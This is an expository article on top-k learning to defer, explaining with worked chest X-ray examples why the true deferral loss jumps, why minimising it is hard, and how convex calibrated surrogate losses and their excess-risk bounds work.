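# Training a Model to Defer to Its Top k Experts: Why the True Loss Jumps and How Convex Calibrated Surrogates Replace It

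## Scores, losses and deferral: what the rest needs

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning in which a system either answers each input itself or passes it to an outside expert. The system learns from past data which choice is likely to give the lowest loss. The experts may be people, such as radiologists, or larger and more expensive models, as when a small language model passes a hard question to a bigger one. In a recent version, top-k deferral, the system consults k options at once for every input.

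Such a system is hard to train because the loss one wants to minimise has no useful gradient for the usual training algorithm to follow. The standard remedy is to train on a smoother loss, and much of the theory consists of proving that minimising this loss leads to the same decisions.

### A chest X-ray and its readers

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without help from an AI. The AI alone got 92.0% of its answers right, the radiologists alone 91.9%, and the radiologists with the AI's help 92.3%. But each option did better on some conditions than on others, and a small network that chose among the three reached 97.5% while sending 38.2% of cases to a human. The network also reached 97.5% when given only the name of the condition and not the image, so most of the gain came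 from knowing which option does best on each condition.

Sun and colleagues had to pool their radiologists into one average reader, since no fixed group had read every film. Suppose instead that a hospital can tell its radiologists apart. For each scan, the system can use its own predictor or consult radiologist A, B or C. Anything the system can select for an input is an *entity*, so here the number of entities, N, is four. The system gives each entity j a number, its *score* s_j, and ranks the entities by score. The *selection set* is the k entities with the highest scores.

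Selecting an entity has a *cost*:

μ_j = α_j × error + β_j

The error is 1 if entity j gets this case wrong and 0 otherwise. Other tasks use other measures, such as the size of a numerical mistake. The weight α_j sets how much that entity's mistakes count. The fee β_j applies whether the entity is right or wrong. It usually represents money for a human expert and computation for a large model, the two cases that *Post-hoc estimators for learning to defer to an expert* mentions.

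Here are some invented numbers for one scan, with every α_j equal to 1.

| Entity | Chance of error on this scan | Fee | Expected cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own predictor | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 1.2 |
| Radiologist A | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 2.0 |
| Radiologist B | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| Radiologist C | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 1.5 |

With k = 1 the system picks A, and with k = 2 the selection set is A and C. Radiologist C almost never errs on a scan like this, but she ranks behind A because of her fee.

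Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Ask One When You Can Ask k?*, use cancer care to illustrate the value of consulting more than one expert. A board of radiologists, pathologists, oncologists and surgeons reviews a patient's case together because each sees a different part of it.

### One stage or two

In *one-stage* deferral, a single model scores the possible answers and the experts together. If the answers are "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" and there are three radiologists, the model produces N = 5 scores. If a label scores highest, the system outputs it, and if a radiologist scores highest, the system sends her the scan. With k = 2, the selection set can contain both a label and a radiologist. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) uses this set-up and the cost formula above for its experts.

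In *two-stage* deferral, engineers keep an existing predictor fixed and train only a separate router (often called a "rejector" in papers), which scores the predictor as one entity and each expert as another. That gives the four rows of the table.

The case for training in one stage is that the predictor can specialise. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, construct an example with two groups of patients, in which the expert is perfect on the larger group and the classifier is linear. A classifier trained first, on all the patients, probably ends up with a line that separates the labels in neither group. If it is trained together with the deferral rule, it can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one properly.

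Two-stage training suits cases where the predictor cannot be retrained. Sun and colleagues note that medical models can be large or proprietary, which makes updating their weights expensive or forbidden. The drawback is that the predictor's weaknesses stay fixed while the router is trained.

### From one scan to the best possible rule

The *loss* on one example is the cost the system incurs on it. Suppose the scan shows pneumonia, and A and C catch it but the predictor and B miss it. The costs of the predictor, A, B and C are then 1.00, 0.10, 1.10 and 0.25, so the total cost M is 2.45. A system that selected A and C has a loss of 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35.

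The training loss is the average of that number over the training data, say 10,000 past scans. The *expected risk* is the same average over every scan the system could receive, each weighted by how likely it is. Nobody can compute it, so the training loss serves as an estimate.

A *conditional probability* is the probability of something given what is already known. For example, the 0.12 in radiologist A's row means that she misreads 12 in 100 scans that look exactly like this one. The *conditional risk* is the average loss over the possible outcomes at one fixed input. Choosing A and C for this scan has a conditional risk of 0.22 + 0.27 = 0.49.

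The *Bayes-optimal rule* is the rule with the lowest expected risk, the one you would follow if you knew all these probabilities. The top-k deferral loss is the sum of the selected entities' costs, so the best rule selects the k entities with the lowest expected cost at each input. Montreuil and colleagues prove this for both set-ups. Any other rule has some *excess risk*, the amount by which its expected loss exceeds the lowest achievable one. Picking A and the predictor on this scan would cost 0.52 on average, which is 0.03 above the minimum.

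The Bayes-optimal rule depends only on the order of the expected costs, so a model that ranks the entities correctly makes optimal decisions even if its scores are far from any real cost or probability.

### Why training needs a substitute

*Gradient descent* trains nearly all neural networks. It calculates how the training loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If the loss has zero slope with respect to a weight, that weight does not move. For example, to minimise (u − 3)² from u = 1 with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent calculates a slope of −4 and moves u to 1.4.

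The deferral loss is hard to train on because each expert is either selected or not. Raising Radiologist C's score from 1.5 to 1.6 leaves the same two people reading the scan, so the loss doesn't change. It changes only when two scores swap places in the ranking, and then it jumps. Its slope is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent has no direction to follow. Researchers therefore train on a *surrogate loss*, a smoother function of the same scores. Mozannar and Sontag describe the usual practice as optimising such functions "in hopes of approximating the minimizers of the original loss". A surrogate gives gradient descent a slope to follow, but the scores that minimise it may rank the entities wrongly, so researchers must prove that they don't.

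Most surrogates start from the *softmax*, which turns a list of scores into positive shares that add up to one by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. The scores in the table become 0.20, 0.44, 0.09 and 0.27. *Cross-entropy*, the standard classification loss, is minus the logarithm of the right option's share. If A were the right option, the cross-entropy would be 0.81, and raising her score from 2.0 to 2.1 would lower it to 0.76. The loss falls even though the ranking stays the same, which gives gradient descent a slope to follow.

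### Convex in the scores, not in the weights

Researchers who study deferral usually want a *convex* surrogate. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. For example, u² equals 0 at u = 0 and 4 at u = 2. The line between those two points has height 2 at the midpoint, u = 1, where u² is only 1. If a point on the graph of a convex function is the lowest in its own neighbourhood, it is also the lowest on the whole graph.

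It matters what the function is convex *in*. Mozannar and Sontag prove that their surrogate is convex in the scores. A deep network computes those scores from its weights through many nonlinear steps, and convexity does not survive the trip. A toy case is enough to show it. Let the score be the product of two weights, s = w₁ × w₂, and let the loss be log(1 + e^(−s)), which is convex in s. The weights (2, 2) and (−2, −2) both give a score of 4 and a loss of 0.018. Halfway between them lie the weights (0, 0), with a score of 0 and a loss of 0.693. The graph rises far above the line that joins the two ends, so the loss is not convex in the weights. (If the scores are a linear function of the weights, as in logistic regression, convexity does carry over.)

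Convexity in the scores makes calibration tractable to prove. For a fixed input, the surrogate's conditional risk is an average of convex functions, so it is convex too. Mozannar and Sontag's proof sets its derivatives to zero, solves for the best scores and checks whether they rank the entities correctly. This identifies the minimum for a model that can output any scores, but it doesn't show whether gradient descent on a particular network, with a particular amount of data, gets near that minimum.

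The X-ray experiment suggests that a consistent surrogate will not necessarily work best on a particular dataset. One of the routers that Sun and colleagues trained used a surrogate with a formal guarantee. Its best result was 94.4%, against 97.5% for a similar network with a plain binary cross-entropy loss, and it fell to about 92%, level with the AI alone, when it also received image features. The same ordering held on two larger datasets, although there the researchers simulated the AI's answers and the AI-assisted readings. This is one study, and the X-ray set is small.

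Some popular surrogates are not convex in the scores. The *comp-sum losses* are a family built on the softmax that includes cross-entropy, the sum-exponential loss, generalized cross-entropy and mean absolute error. *Why Ask One When You Can Ask k?* describes its surrogates from this family as convex. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, works out the second derivatives and finds that generalized cross-entropy and mean absolute error can curve downward. Mean absolute error, which is one minus the softmax share of the right option, gives a simple example. With two options, if the right one trails the other by 4, 2 and 0, the loss is 0.98, 0.88 and 0.50. If the loss were convex, the middle value would be at most the average of the outer two, 0.74. Cross-entropy and the sum-exponential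 loss are convex.

### Where the idea came from

The oldest forerunner of deferral is the reject option. C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) gave the optimal rule for a recognition system that may decline to answer. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and declining has a fixed loss λ, the system should answer only when its most likely label has a probability of at least 1 − λ. For λ = 0.2, that threshold is 80%. In the notation above, Chow's system has one extra entity with α = 0 and β = λ, an expert whose loss is λ on every input.

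Real experts do make mistakes, and different ones on different cases. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017; published at NeurIPS 2018) addressed this and introduced learning to defer under that name. Their example is a model that is bad at spotting melanomas without pigment. Under the reject option, it should pass those cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer, however unsure it is. They also showed that the reject option is the special case of deferral in which the expert's loss is constant.

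A loss that could train such a system properly took longer to find. In 2016 Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri trained a predictor and a rejector together for problems with two labels, but in 2019 Ni and colleagues showed that the same construction cannot be consistent with more than two labels. Mozannar and Sontag avoided this problem in 2020 by scoring deferral as an extra label. Others then extended the method to several experts, though the system still chose only one of them for each input.

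Montreuil and colleagues dropped that restriction in the top-k paper, posted in 2025 and presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. Their system selects the k entities with the highest scores, and each one adds to the loss.

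## The top-k deferral loss and why it jumps

The top-k deferral loss adds up the costs of the selected entities:

loss = sum of μ_j over every entity j in the selection set

Montreuil and colleagues use this definition for both one-stage and two-stage deferral. With k = 1, the sum has a single term and the formula matches the older loss for deferring to one expert. With k = N, the system consults all N, so the loss equals the total cost M whatever the scores are.

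### Why not just check for the right answer?

Top-k classification, where a model names k labels instead of one, has a simpler loss, which is 0 if the true label is among the k and 1 if it isn't. Yang and Koyejo (2019), in *On the Consistency of Top-k Surrogate Losses*, give the example of a photograph of a park with a pond, for which "park" and "pond" are both fair answers.

Montreuil and colleagues give three reasons why the top-k classification loss is unsuitable for deferral. First, it ignores how reliable the experts are. Suppose the selection set for a pneumonia scan contains the label "pneumonia" and one radiologist. The true label is in the set, so the loss is 0 whether or not she reads the scan correctly. Second, it ignores fees. Adding radiologists B and C would never raise the loss, although the hospital would pay 0.35 more. Third, it doesn't split into one term per entity. Suppose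 an expert who names the true label counts as a hit, and the only hits in the set are two experts. Dropping either one leaves the loss at 0, but dropping both raises it to 1, so neither expert contributes a fixed amount. In the top-k deferral loss, which is a sum of costs, each entity does contribute a fixed amount. The best rule is therefore to take the k entities with the lowest expected costs, and the convex surrogate for the deferral loss also has one term per entity.

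When every entity is a label with loss 1 if wrong and 0 if right, the top-k deferral loss equals the top-k classification loss plus k − 1. A set of k labels then has a total loss of k − 1 if it includes the true label and k if it doesn't. The two losses differ by more than a constant only when experts or fees are involved.

Adding up costs has two drawbacks. First, the loss includes the full cost of an expert's mistake even when the combined answer is right. This happens, for example, when three radiologists vote, which is one of the ways Montreuil and colleagues suggest for combining answers, and the vote comes out right although one of them is wrong. Second, the loss can't fall as k grows, because no cost is negative. On the scan from the hospital example, A alone cost 0.10, while A and C together cost 0.35. A system that chose k by minimising this loss would always consult a single entity,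 so learning how many to ask requires a different loss.

### One scan, three entities

Suppose k is 2 and the system's own predictor misreads a scan, at a cost of 1.0. A junior and a senior radiologist both read it correctly, so their costs are just their fees, 0.1 and 0.3 respectively.

| Scores (predictor, junior, senior) | Selection set | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 2.0, 0.49 | predictor, junior | 1.1 |
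| 0.50, 2.0, 0.499 | predictor, junior | 1.1 |
| 0.50, 2.0, 0.51 | junior, senior | 0.4 |
| 0.50, 2.0, 5.0 | junior, senior | 0.4 |
| 0.50, 0.40, 0.49 | predictor, senior | 1.3 |

In the first row, the loss includes the predictor's mistake. The senior radiologist is a better choice than the predictor, so raising her score from 0.49 to 0.499 is an improvement, but the loss stays at 1.1. At 0.51 her score passes the predictor's and the loss drops to 0.4. The drop of 0.7 is the difference between the predictor's cost and hers. Raising her score to 5.0 also puts her ahead of the junior radiologist, but the same two people still read the scan, so the loss stays at 0.4.

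### The general shape

The same pattern holds for any N and k. As the scores vary, the loss stays constant as long as the selection set does, even if the order of entities changes within or outside the set. It can jump only where the k-th and (k+1)-th highest scores tie, because that is where one entity replaces another in the set. The loss then changes by the cost of the entity that enters minus the cost of the one that leaves, so it doesn't jump if the two costs are equal.

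So on any one example the loss takes at most "N choose k" different values, one for each possible selection set. In the table it takes three values: 0.4, 1.1 and 1.3. With 20 entities and k = 5, it can take up to 15,504.

The loss depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying them all by ten or adding 3 to each doesn't change it. It therefore doesn't measure how close a wrong decision was to being right. The loss is 1.1 whether the senior radiologist's score is 0.01 or 100 below the predictor's.

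When scores tie exactly, the loss depends on the tie-breaking rule. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2024), in *Cardinality-Aware Set Prediction and Top-k Classification*, pick the label with the highest index. Under that rule, a tie at 0.50 between the predictor (entity 1) and the senior radiologist (entity 3) would give 0.4. Yang and Koyejo allow any tie-breaking rule and plan for the worst one, which would give 1.1. Montreuil and colleagues assume that scores never tie.

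The gradient is zero away from the ties and undefined at a jump. Estimating the slope between 0.49 and 0.51 gives −0.7/0.02 = −35, narrowing the interval to 0.4999 and 0.5001 gives −3,500, and the magnitude grows without limit as the interval shrinks.

A more powerful network does not help. Gradient descent uses the chain rule to compute the slope for each weight, multiplying the slope of the loss with respect to each score by the slope of that score with respect to the weight. The slopes of the loss with respect to the scores are all zero, so the products are too.

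### The average has a slope that no single example has

Averaging the loss over the whole population of scans often smooths out the steps, but this doesn't help gradient descent.

Let x be a random number, uniform between 0 and 1, and let the loss be 1 when x exceeds a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. The expected loss is the probability that x exceeds θ, which is 1 − θ. Its slope is −1, so raising θ reduces the expected loss. For a single example, such as x = 0.7, the loss is 1 for every θ below 0.7 and 0 for every θ above it, so its slope at θ = 0.5 is 0. The same is true of every other x except 0.5 itself, which has probability zero. Averaging these slopes over a million examples therefore gives 0, even though the slope of the expected loss is −1.

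The slope of the average loss comes from the examples that change sides as θ moves. Raising θ from 0.50 to 0.51 takes the 1% of examples in between from a loss of 1 to a loss of 0. The average loss falls by 0.01 over a step of 0.01, so the slope is −1. The gradient of a single example's loss doesn't capture this, because an infinitely small change in θ doesn't move any given example to the other side.

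Deferral works the same way. Suppose that many scans have the costs in the table, that the junior radiologist always ranks first, and that the senior radiologist's lead over the predictor is spread evenly from −1 to 1 across scans. Raising all the senior radiologist's scores by 0.01 moves 0.5% of the scans past the tie, and the loss on each of those scans falls by 0.7. The expected loss therefore falls by 0.0035, a slope of −0.35. In general, the slope depends on how many scans lie near the tie and on the difference in cost there.

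Increasing the training set from 10,000 scans to a million makes the jumps in the training loss smaller, but the loss is still flat between them.

*Systematically Differentiating Parametric Discontinuities* (Bangaru, Michel and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with almost the same integral, taken from 0 to 1 over a function with a step inside that range. Differentiating the integral gives 1, but sampling first and then differentiating gives 0. The researchers built a language, *Teg*, that differentiates before sampling. According to its code page, PyTorch and TensorFlow normally sample first.

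The order of the gradient and the average can be swapped if the loss is Lipschitz, meaning that a change in the input never changes the loss by more than a fixed multiple of that change. In *Differential ML with a Difference*, Glasserman and Karmarkar (2025) give the rule of thumb that the swap typically works when the function is continuous and fails otherwise. They trained networks to price a digital option, which pays a fixed amount if a stock ends above a set price and nothing if it doesn't. A network trained only on sampled payoffs had an error of 3.86. Training it to also match the slopes of the individual payoffs, which are all zero, made its price curve too flat and raised the error to 19.71. Using unbiased slope estimates instead reduced the error to 1.01. They point out that more samples can reduce random noise but not the bias from the zero slopes.

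The error is also hard to spot from the gradients. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) works through a step function with random noise added to its input. Every sampled gradient is zero, so the samples have zero variance, but the true gradient isn't zero. Anyone who judged the estimate by the variance of its samples would think it was exact.

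Estimates that use only the values of the loss avoid the bias. Suh and colleagues add noise w to the parameter, evaluate the loss, multiply it by w/σ² (σ² is the variance of the noise) and average the results. If the loss tends to be higher when w is positive, the average is positive. For a step from 0 to 1 at zero, with σ = 1 and the parameter at zero, the formula gives about 0.40, the correct slope of the noise-smoothed loss. However, such estimates are often very noisy, and they follow the gradient of the smoothed loss rather than the original. Adding noise to the scores in a deferral system is one way to smooth the ranking, which is the main alternative to training on a surrogate.

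### How hard is direct minimisation?

Hardness results limit how well we can search for the best weights without gradients. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem in NP, a large class that includes many scheduling and logic puzzles. "Fast" means that the running time grows no quicker than some fixed power of the input size. Most computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm exists for any NP-hard problem.

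The best-studied case is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, with a *linear classifier* (or halfspace), which labels each point by which side of a flat boundary it falls on. When examples have yes/no features, a *monomial* is a rule that requires several of them at once, such as "fever and cough and not vaccinated". A linear classifier can express any monomial. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) proves that, for any constant ε above zero, it is NP-hard to find a linear classifier that labels a fraction 1/2 + ε of the examples correctly, even when some monomial labels 1 − ε of them correctly. With ε = 0.01, it is NP-hard to find a linear classifier that is right 51% of the time, even though a monomial that is right 99% of the time exists. The better of always answering "yes" and always answering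 "no" is already right at least 50% of the time. The first hardness results were much weaker. Amaldi and Kann showed that it is NP-hard to get within a factor of 261/262 of the best agreement. Guruswami and Raghavendra, and separately Feldman with other co-authors, later proved the 1/2 + ε result for data that some linear classifier fits almost perfectly. The 2010 theorem shows that the problem stays hard even when a rule as simple as a monomial fits the data that well.

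The conditions matter, though:

- The theorem is about worst-case data, in which the 1% of exceptions can sit anywhere. If the wrong labels fall at random, efficient algorithms exist. If there are no wrong labels at all, linear programming finds a perfect linear classifier quickly.
- The algorithm must output a linear classifier. For algorithms that may output any kind of classifier, *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) reports no NP-hardness results, only hardness under assumptions from cryptography and about average-case problems.

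The result also holds for top-k deferral with linear scores. Suppose that on every scan exactly one of the predictor and radiologist A is right, and neither charges a fee. With k = 1, choosing between them is the same problem as labelling each scan "predictor" or "A" with a linear classifier. For larger k, suppose there are also k − 1 experts who are always right and free. Selecting all of them is always optimal, which leaves one place for either the predictor or A, so minimising the loss is as hard as before.

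Cortes and colleagues state in passing, without proof, that minimising the top-k classification loss is also NP-hard "for common hypothesis sets" (common types of model). For k = 1, this is the hardness result for the zero-one loss.

Deferral can be hard even where ordinary classification is easy. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, studied problems with two labels, one human expert, a linear classifier and a linear router. They assumed that some pair of classifier and router makes no mistakes at all. Even then, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a pair with an error of 1/2 − ε unless NP = RP. (RP is the class of problems that a fast randomised algorithm can solve with errors on one side only, and few researchers expect the two to be equal.)

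Their proof starts from the known hard problem of learning a rule under which a point is positive only if it lies on the correct side of two boundaries. It assumes a human who always answers "negative". The router sends the human every point on the wrong side of one boundary, and the classifier applies the other boundary to the rest. Anyone who could train this system well could therefore learn the two-boundary rule. The theorem covers a classifier and a router with one flat boundary each. It does not apply directly to a one-stage system that scores every entity linearly and takes the highest, because that system divides up the inputs differently.

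For linear models, Mozannar and colleagues also give an exact method, a mixed-integer linear program, in which a solver searches over both yes/no and continuous variables. With n training examples, the program has 2n yes/no variables and 4n constraints, and it works only for moderately sized problems.

### Jumps, flat stretches and hardness

Discontinuity and flat regions are independent properties of a loss, and neither is what makes minimising the top-k loss NP-hard. Papers on these losses tend to conflate the three obstacles. Montreuil and colleagues attribute the infeasibility of minimising the top-k classification loss to its discontinuity, and Yang and Koyejo call the top-k error computationally hard to minimise "because it is discontinuous and only has zero gradients".

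When a function jumps, the average of its sampled gradients can differ from the gradient of its average. Sornwanee (2026), in *Differentiable Integer Programming is not Differentiable*, gives a simple example. Let ε be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the function equal x if ε is at most x and 0 otherwise. Its average is x², with slope 2x. The sampled slopes are 1 or 0, and they average x, half the true slope. The other half comes from the function's jump from 0 to x when x reaches ε. Sornwanee found this mistake in a 2025 paper on integer programming by Geng and colleagues, whose smoother loss still jumped. In a one-variable test case, the faulty gradient led to better answers than the correct gradient of the same loss would have, which may be why the method seemed to work.

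Flat parts of a loss cause fewer problems in training when the loss has no jumps. For example, a ramp loss is 1 when an entity trails by more than one point, 0 when it leads by more than one, and a straight line in between. Examples far from the tie have zero gradient, but examples near it don't, and the sampled gradients average to the gradient of the expected loss. Training can still stall if nearly every example lies on a flat part.

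Minimizing the loss remains hard even without jumps or zero slopes. Replacing the zero-one loss with a smooth S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and passes through 1/2 at the boundary removes both problems. If some linear rule misclassifies 1% of the examples, scaling up its weights brings its average smooth loss down to about 0.01. Each misclassified example adds at least 1/2 to the total, so any weights with an average smooth loss near 0.01 misclassify at most about 2% of the examples. Finding such weights is NP-hard by Feldman and colleagues' theorem, so minimizing the smooth loss is hard too.

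A loss can also be flat between jumps and still be easy to minimise. In the uniform example, the threshold θ can split 10,000 examples in at most 10,001 ways, and a computer can try them all almost instantly. The search becomes hard when there are many weights and the loss on each example depends on all of them.

A convex surrogate avoids all three obstacles, because gradient descent can minimise it efficiently when the scores are linear. But minimising the true loss is still hard, so if P ≠ NP, there must be datasets on which the linear scores that minimise the surrogate make much worse decisions than the best linear scores. Mozannar and colleagues built a synthetic dataset on which some linear classifier and router have zero error, but every earlier method they tried, including the consistent surrogates, failed to find a good pair. A proof of calibration does not rule this out, because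 it assumes the model can produce any scores for each input.

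## Binary classification: what it means for a surrogate to be calibrated

The theory of calibrated surrogates began with problems that have two possible answers. Suppose a scan either shows pneumonia (label +1) or doesn't (label −1). The model gives the scan one score f, and the system answers "pneumonia" if f is above zero and "no pneumonia" otherwise. Choosing between the predictor and radiologist A can take the same form, with f equal to A's score minus the predictor's.

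The *margin* m is the label times the score. With a score of 2, a scan that shows pneumonia has a margin of 2 and a healthy one has a margin of −2, so the margin is positive when the answer is right. The true loss here is the zero-one loss, which jumps from 1 to 0 as the margin passes zero. A *margin loss* φ(m) is a surrogate that depends only on the margin. Common ones are:

- the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), which support vector machines use
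- the squared hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m)²
- the exponential loss, e^(−m), which the AdaBoost algorithm uses
- the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), which is cross-entropy with two options

In the early 2000s most researchers regarded these losses as a computational shortcut. Zhang (2004), in *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization*, bounded the classification error that results from minimising them. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, found the exact condition under which minimising such a loss leads to the right decisions.

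### The right side of zero

Take one scan and let η be the probability that it shows pneumonia. With probability η the margin is f, and otherwise it is −f, so the conditional risk of a margin loss is

conditional risk at f = η φ(f) + (1 − η) φ(−f)

With the logistic loss and η = 0.7, a score of 0 has a conditional risk of 0.693, a score of 0.5 has 0.624 and a score of 2 has 0.727. Setting the slope to zero gives e^f = 0.7/0.3, so the best score is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Its conditional risk is 0.611. Because this score is positive, the system predicts "pneumonia", which is the Bayes-optimal decision.

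A surrogate is *calibrated* if this works for every η except 1/2, where both answers are equally good. More exactly, for each such η, the lowest conditional risk among scores on the wrong side of zero (counting zero itself) must be strictly higher than the lowest among all scores. In the example, the best score on the wrong side is 0, and its risk of 0.693 is higher than the overall minimum of 0.611. The definition compares risks instead of checking the sign of the best score because a best score may not exist. When η = 1, for instance, the logistic loss keeps falling as f grows.

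Bartlett and colleagues prove that a surrogate is calibrated if and only if it is consistent. Consistency means that, for every data distribution, any sequence of models whose excess surrogate risk goes to zero also has excess zero-one risk going to zero.

A surrogate that is calibrated in this sense doesn't necessarily give calibrated probabilities. The logistic loss is calibrated in both senses, since 1/(1 + e^(−f)) turns the score of 0.85 back into 0.7. With the hinge loss, the best score is 1 whenever η is above 1/2, so scans with a 51% and a 99% chance of pneumonia get the same score. The hinge loss is still a calibrated surrogate, but Zhang points out that its scores give no reliable information about confidence.

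### A convex loss that fails

The perceptron loss, max(0, −m), is convex. It is zero for a right answer and equals the size of the margin for a wrong one. For a scan with η = 0.7, its conditional risk is 0.3f when f is positive and 0.7|f| when f is negative, so the minimum is at f = 0. For η = 0.99 the slopes are 0.01 and 0.99, and the minimum is still at 0. A model that gives every scan a score of 0 therefore minimises the perceptron loss on any dataset, even though it doesn't separate sick patients from healthy ones.

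Avoiding exact zeros does not help either. Suppose η is 0.7 on every scan and training produces scores of −0.1, then −0.01, then −0.001. The surrogate's excess risk falls from 0.07 to 0.007 to 0.0007. But at all three scores the system answers "no pneumonia" every time and is wrong on 70% of scans. The best rule is wrong on 30%, so the true excess risk stays at 0.4.

### The slope at zero

Bartlett and colleagues prove that a convex margin loss is calibrated if and only if it is differentiable at zero and its slope there is negative. This condition is easy to check.

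Suppose φ is differentiable at 0. The slope of the conditional risk at f = 0 is then (2η − 1)φ′(0), which is negative if φ′(0) < 0 and η > 1/2. Because the conditional risk is convex, it lies on or above its tangent line at f = 0, so no negative score has a lower risk than f = 0, and some positive score does. The case η < 1/2 is symmetric. If φ′(0) ≥ 0, convexity implies that no score with the correct sign has a lower risk than f = 0.

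Suppose that φ has a kink at zero, with slope a on the left and a larger slope b on the right. Just to the right of f = 0, the slope of the conditional risk is ηb − (1 − η)a. At η = 1/2 this equals (b − a)/2, which is positive, so it is also positive for η slightly above 1/2. For those scans, any positive score has a higher conditional risk than a score of zero, even though "pneumonia" is the better answer. The perceptron loss has a = −1 and b = 0, so the slope is 1 − η and the loss fails in this way for every η between 1/2 and 1.

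A kink can also do less damage. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to e^(−2m) for margins up to zero and e^(−m) above it, which is strictly convex and always decreasing. Its best score is 0 whenever η is between 1/3 and 2/3. At η = 0.7 the best score is about 0.05, which has the correct sign, so a test on data with clear labels would probably not reveal the problem. The hinge loss also has a kink, but at a margin of 1, where it does no harm.

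The squared loss (1 − m)² is calibrated because it is convex with a slope of −2 at zero. For η = 0.7, its best score is 0.4. It is calibrated even though it is 4 for a right answer with a margin of 3 and only 2.25 for a wrong answer with a margin of −0.5. A calibrated loss doesn't have to be convex. Bartlett and colleagues show that the S-shaped loss 1 − tanh(m) is calibrated, but it isn't convex, so it lacks the computational advantage of convex losses.

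### Why an upper bound is not the reason

Researchers often justify a surrogate by noting that it is never below the zero-one loss, so reducing it also lowers an upper bound on the error. Lin (2001) objected in *A Note on Margin-based Loss Functions in Classification* that minimising an upper bound is quite different from minimising the original function, especially when the bound is loose.

Being an upper bound is neither sufficient nor necessary for calibration. The two-part exponential loss above is an upper bound, because it is at least 1 for every wrong answer and positive for every right one, but it isn't calibrated. The logistic loss is calibrated but isn't an upper bound, because it is 0.693 at a margin of zero and stays below 1 until the margin drops to about −0.54. Dividing it by log 2 makes it an upper bound without changing which scores are best. Bartlett and colleagues prove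 that some positive multiple of any calibrated margin loss is an upper bound, which helps explain why the two properties so often occur together.

The upper bound is also too high to be useful on noisy data. If η is 0.7 on every scan, the lowest possible hinge loss is 0.6, which guarantees only that the error is at most 60%. A coin toss has an error of 50%, and the best rule has an error of 30%. Lin, crediting Jiang, argues that an error rate means little until one compares it with the best achievable rate. An error of 20% may be excellent when the two classes overlap heavily and poor when they barely overlap.

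### From surrogate excess to true excess

A surrogate is either calibrated or not. In practice no one minimises a surrogate exactly, so it also matters how large the true excess risk can be for a given excess surrogate risk.

Start with one input, and let t = |2η − 1|, the difference between the probabilities of the two labels. At η = 0.7, t is 0.4. The wrong answer raises the true conditional risk by t. It also requires a score on the wrong side of zero, where a convex calibrated loss has a conditional risk of at least φ(0). The surrogate excess at that input is therefore at least

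ψ(t) = φ(0) − (lowest conditional risk when η = (1 + t)/2)

This function ψ is the *ψ-transform*. An input with the right answer has zero true excess, and ψ(0) = 0, so at every input ψ(true excess) is at most the surrogate excess. Since ψ is convex, its value at an average is at most the average of its values. Averaging over all inputs then gives the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues:

ψ(true excess risk) ≤ surrogate excess risk

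The lowest conditional risk of the hinge loss is 1 − t, so ψ(t) = t. For the exponential loss it is 2√(η(1 − η)), which equals √(1 − t²), so ψ(t) = 1 − √(1 − t²). For the logistic loss it is the entropy −η log η − (1 − η) log(1 − η), which gives the last row of the table.

| Loss | Best score at η | ψ(t) | Largest true excess when surrogate excess is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 if η > 1/2, −1 if η < 1/2 | t | 0.02 |
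| Squared hinge | 2η − 1 | t² | 0.14 |
| Exponential | ½ log(η/(1 − η)) | 1 − √(1 − t²) | 0.20 |
| Logistic | log(η/(1 − η)) | ½[(1 + t) log(1 + t) + (1 − t) log(1 − t)] | 0.20 |

For the exponential loss, solving 1 − √(1 − t²) = 0.02 gives t² = 0.0396, so the guarantee t is about 0.20. Reducing it to 0.02 would take a surrogate excess of about 0.0002. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because multiplying a loss by ten also multiplies its excess by ten, but rescaling doesn't remove the difference in shape. Halving the guarantee requires halving the surrogate excess with the hinge loss, and cutting it to about a quarter with the other three.

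These guarantees can't be improved without assumptions about the data. Suppose that every scan has a 60% chance of showing pneumonia and that a model trained with the exponential loss scores each one just below zero. Its average loss is 1.00, close to the minimum of 0.98, so training would seem almost finished. But the model predicts the less likely answer on every scan, and its true excess risk is 0.2.

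The bound is much tighter when few inputs are close calls. Suppose one label has a probability of at least 90% on every scan, so t is at least 0.8. The ratio ψ(t)/t never decreases as t grows, so the true excess is at most 0.8/ψ(0.8) times the surrogate excess. For the exponential loss, ψ(0.8) is 0.4, so the factor is 2, and a surrogate excess of 0.02 means a true excess of at most 0.04. Bartlett and colleagues prove a version for data in which close calls exist but are rare.

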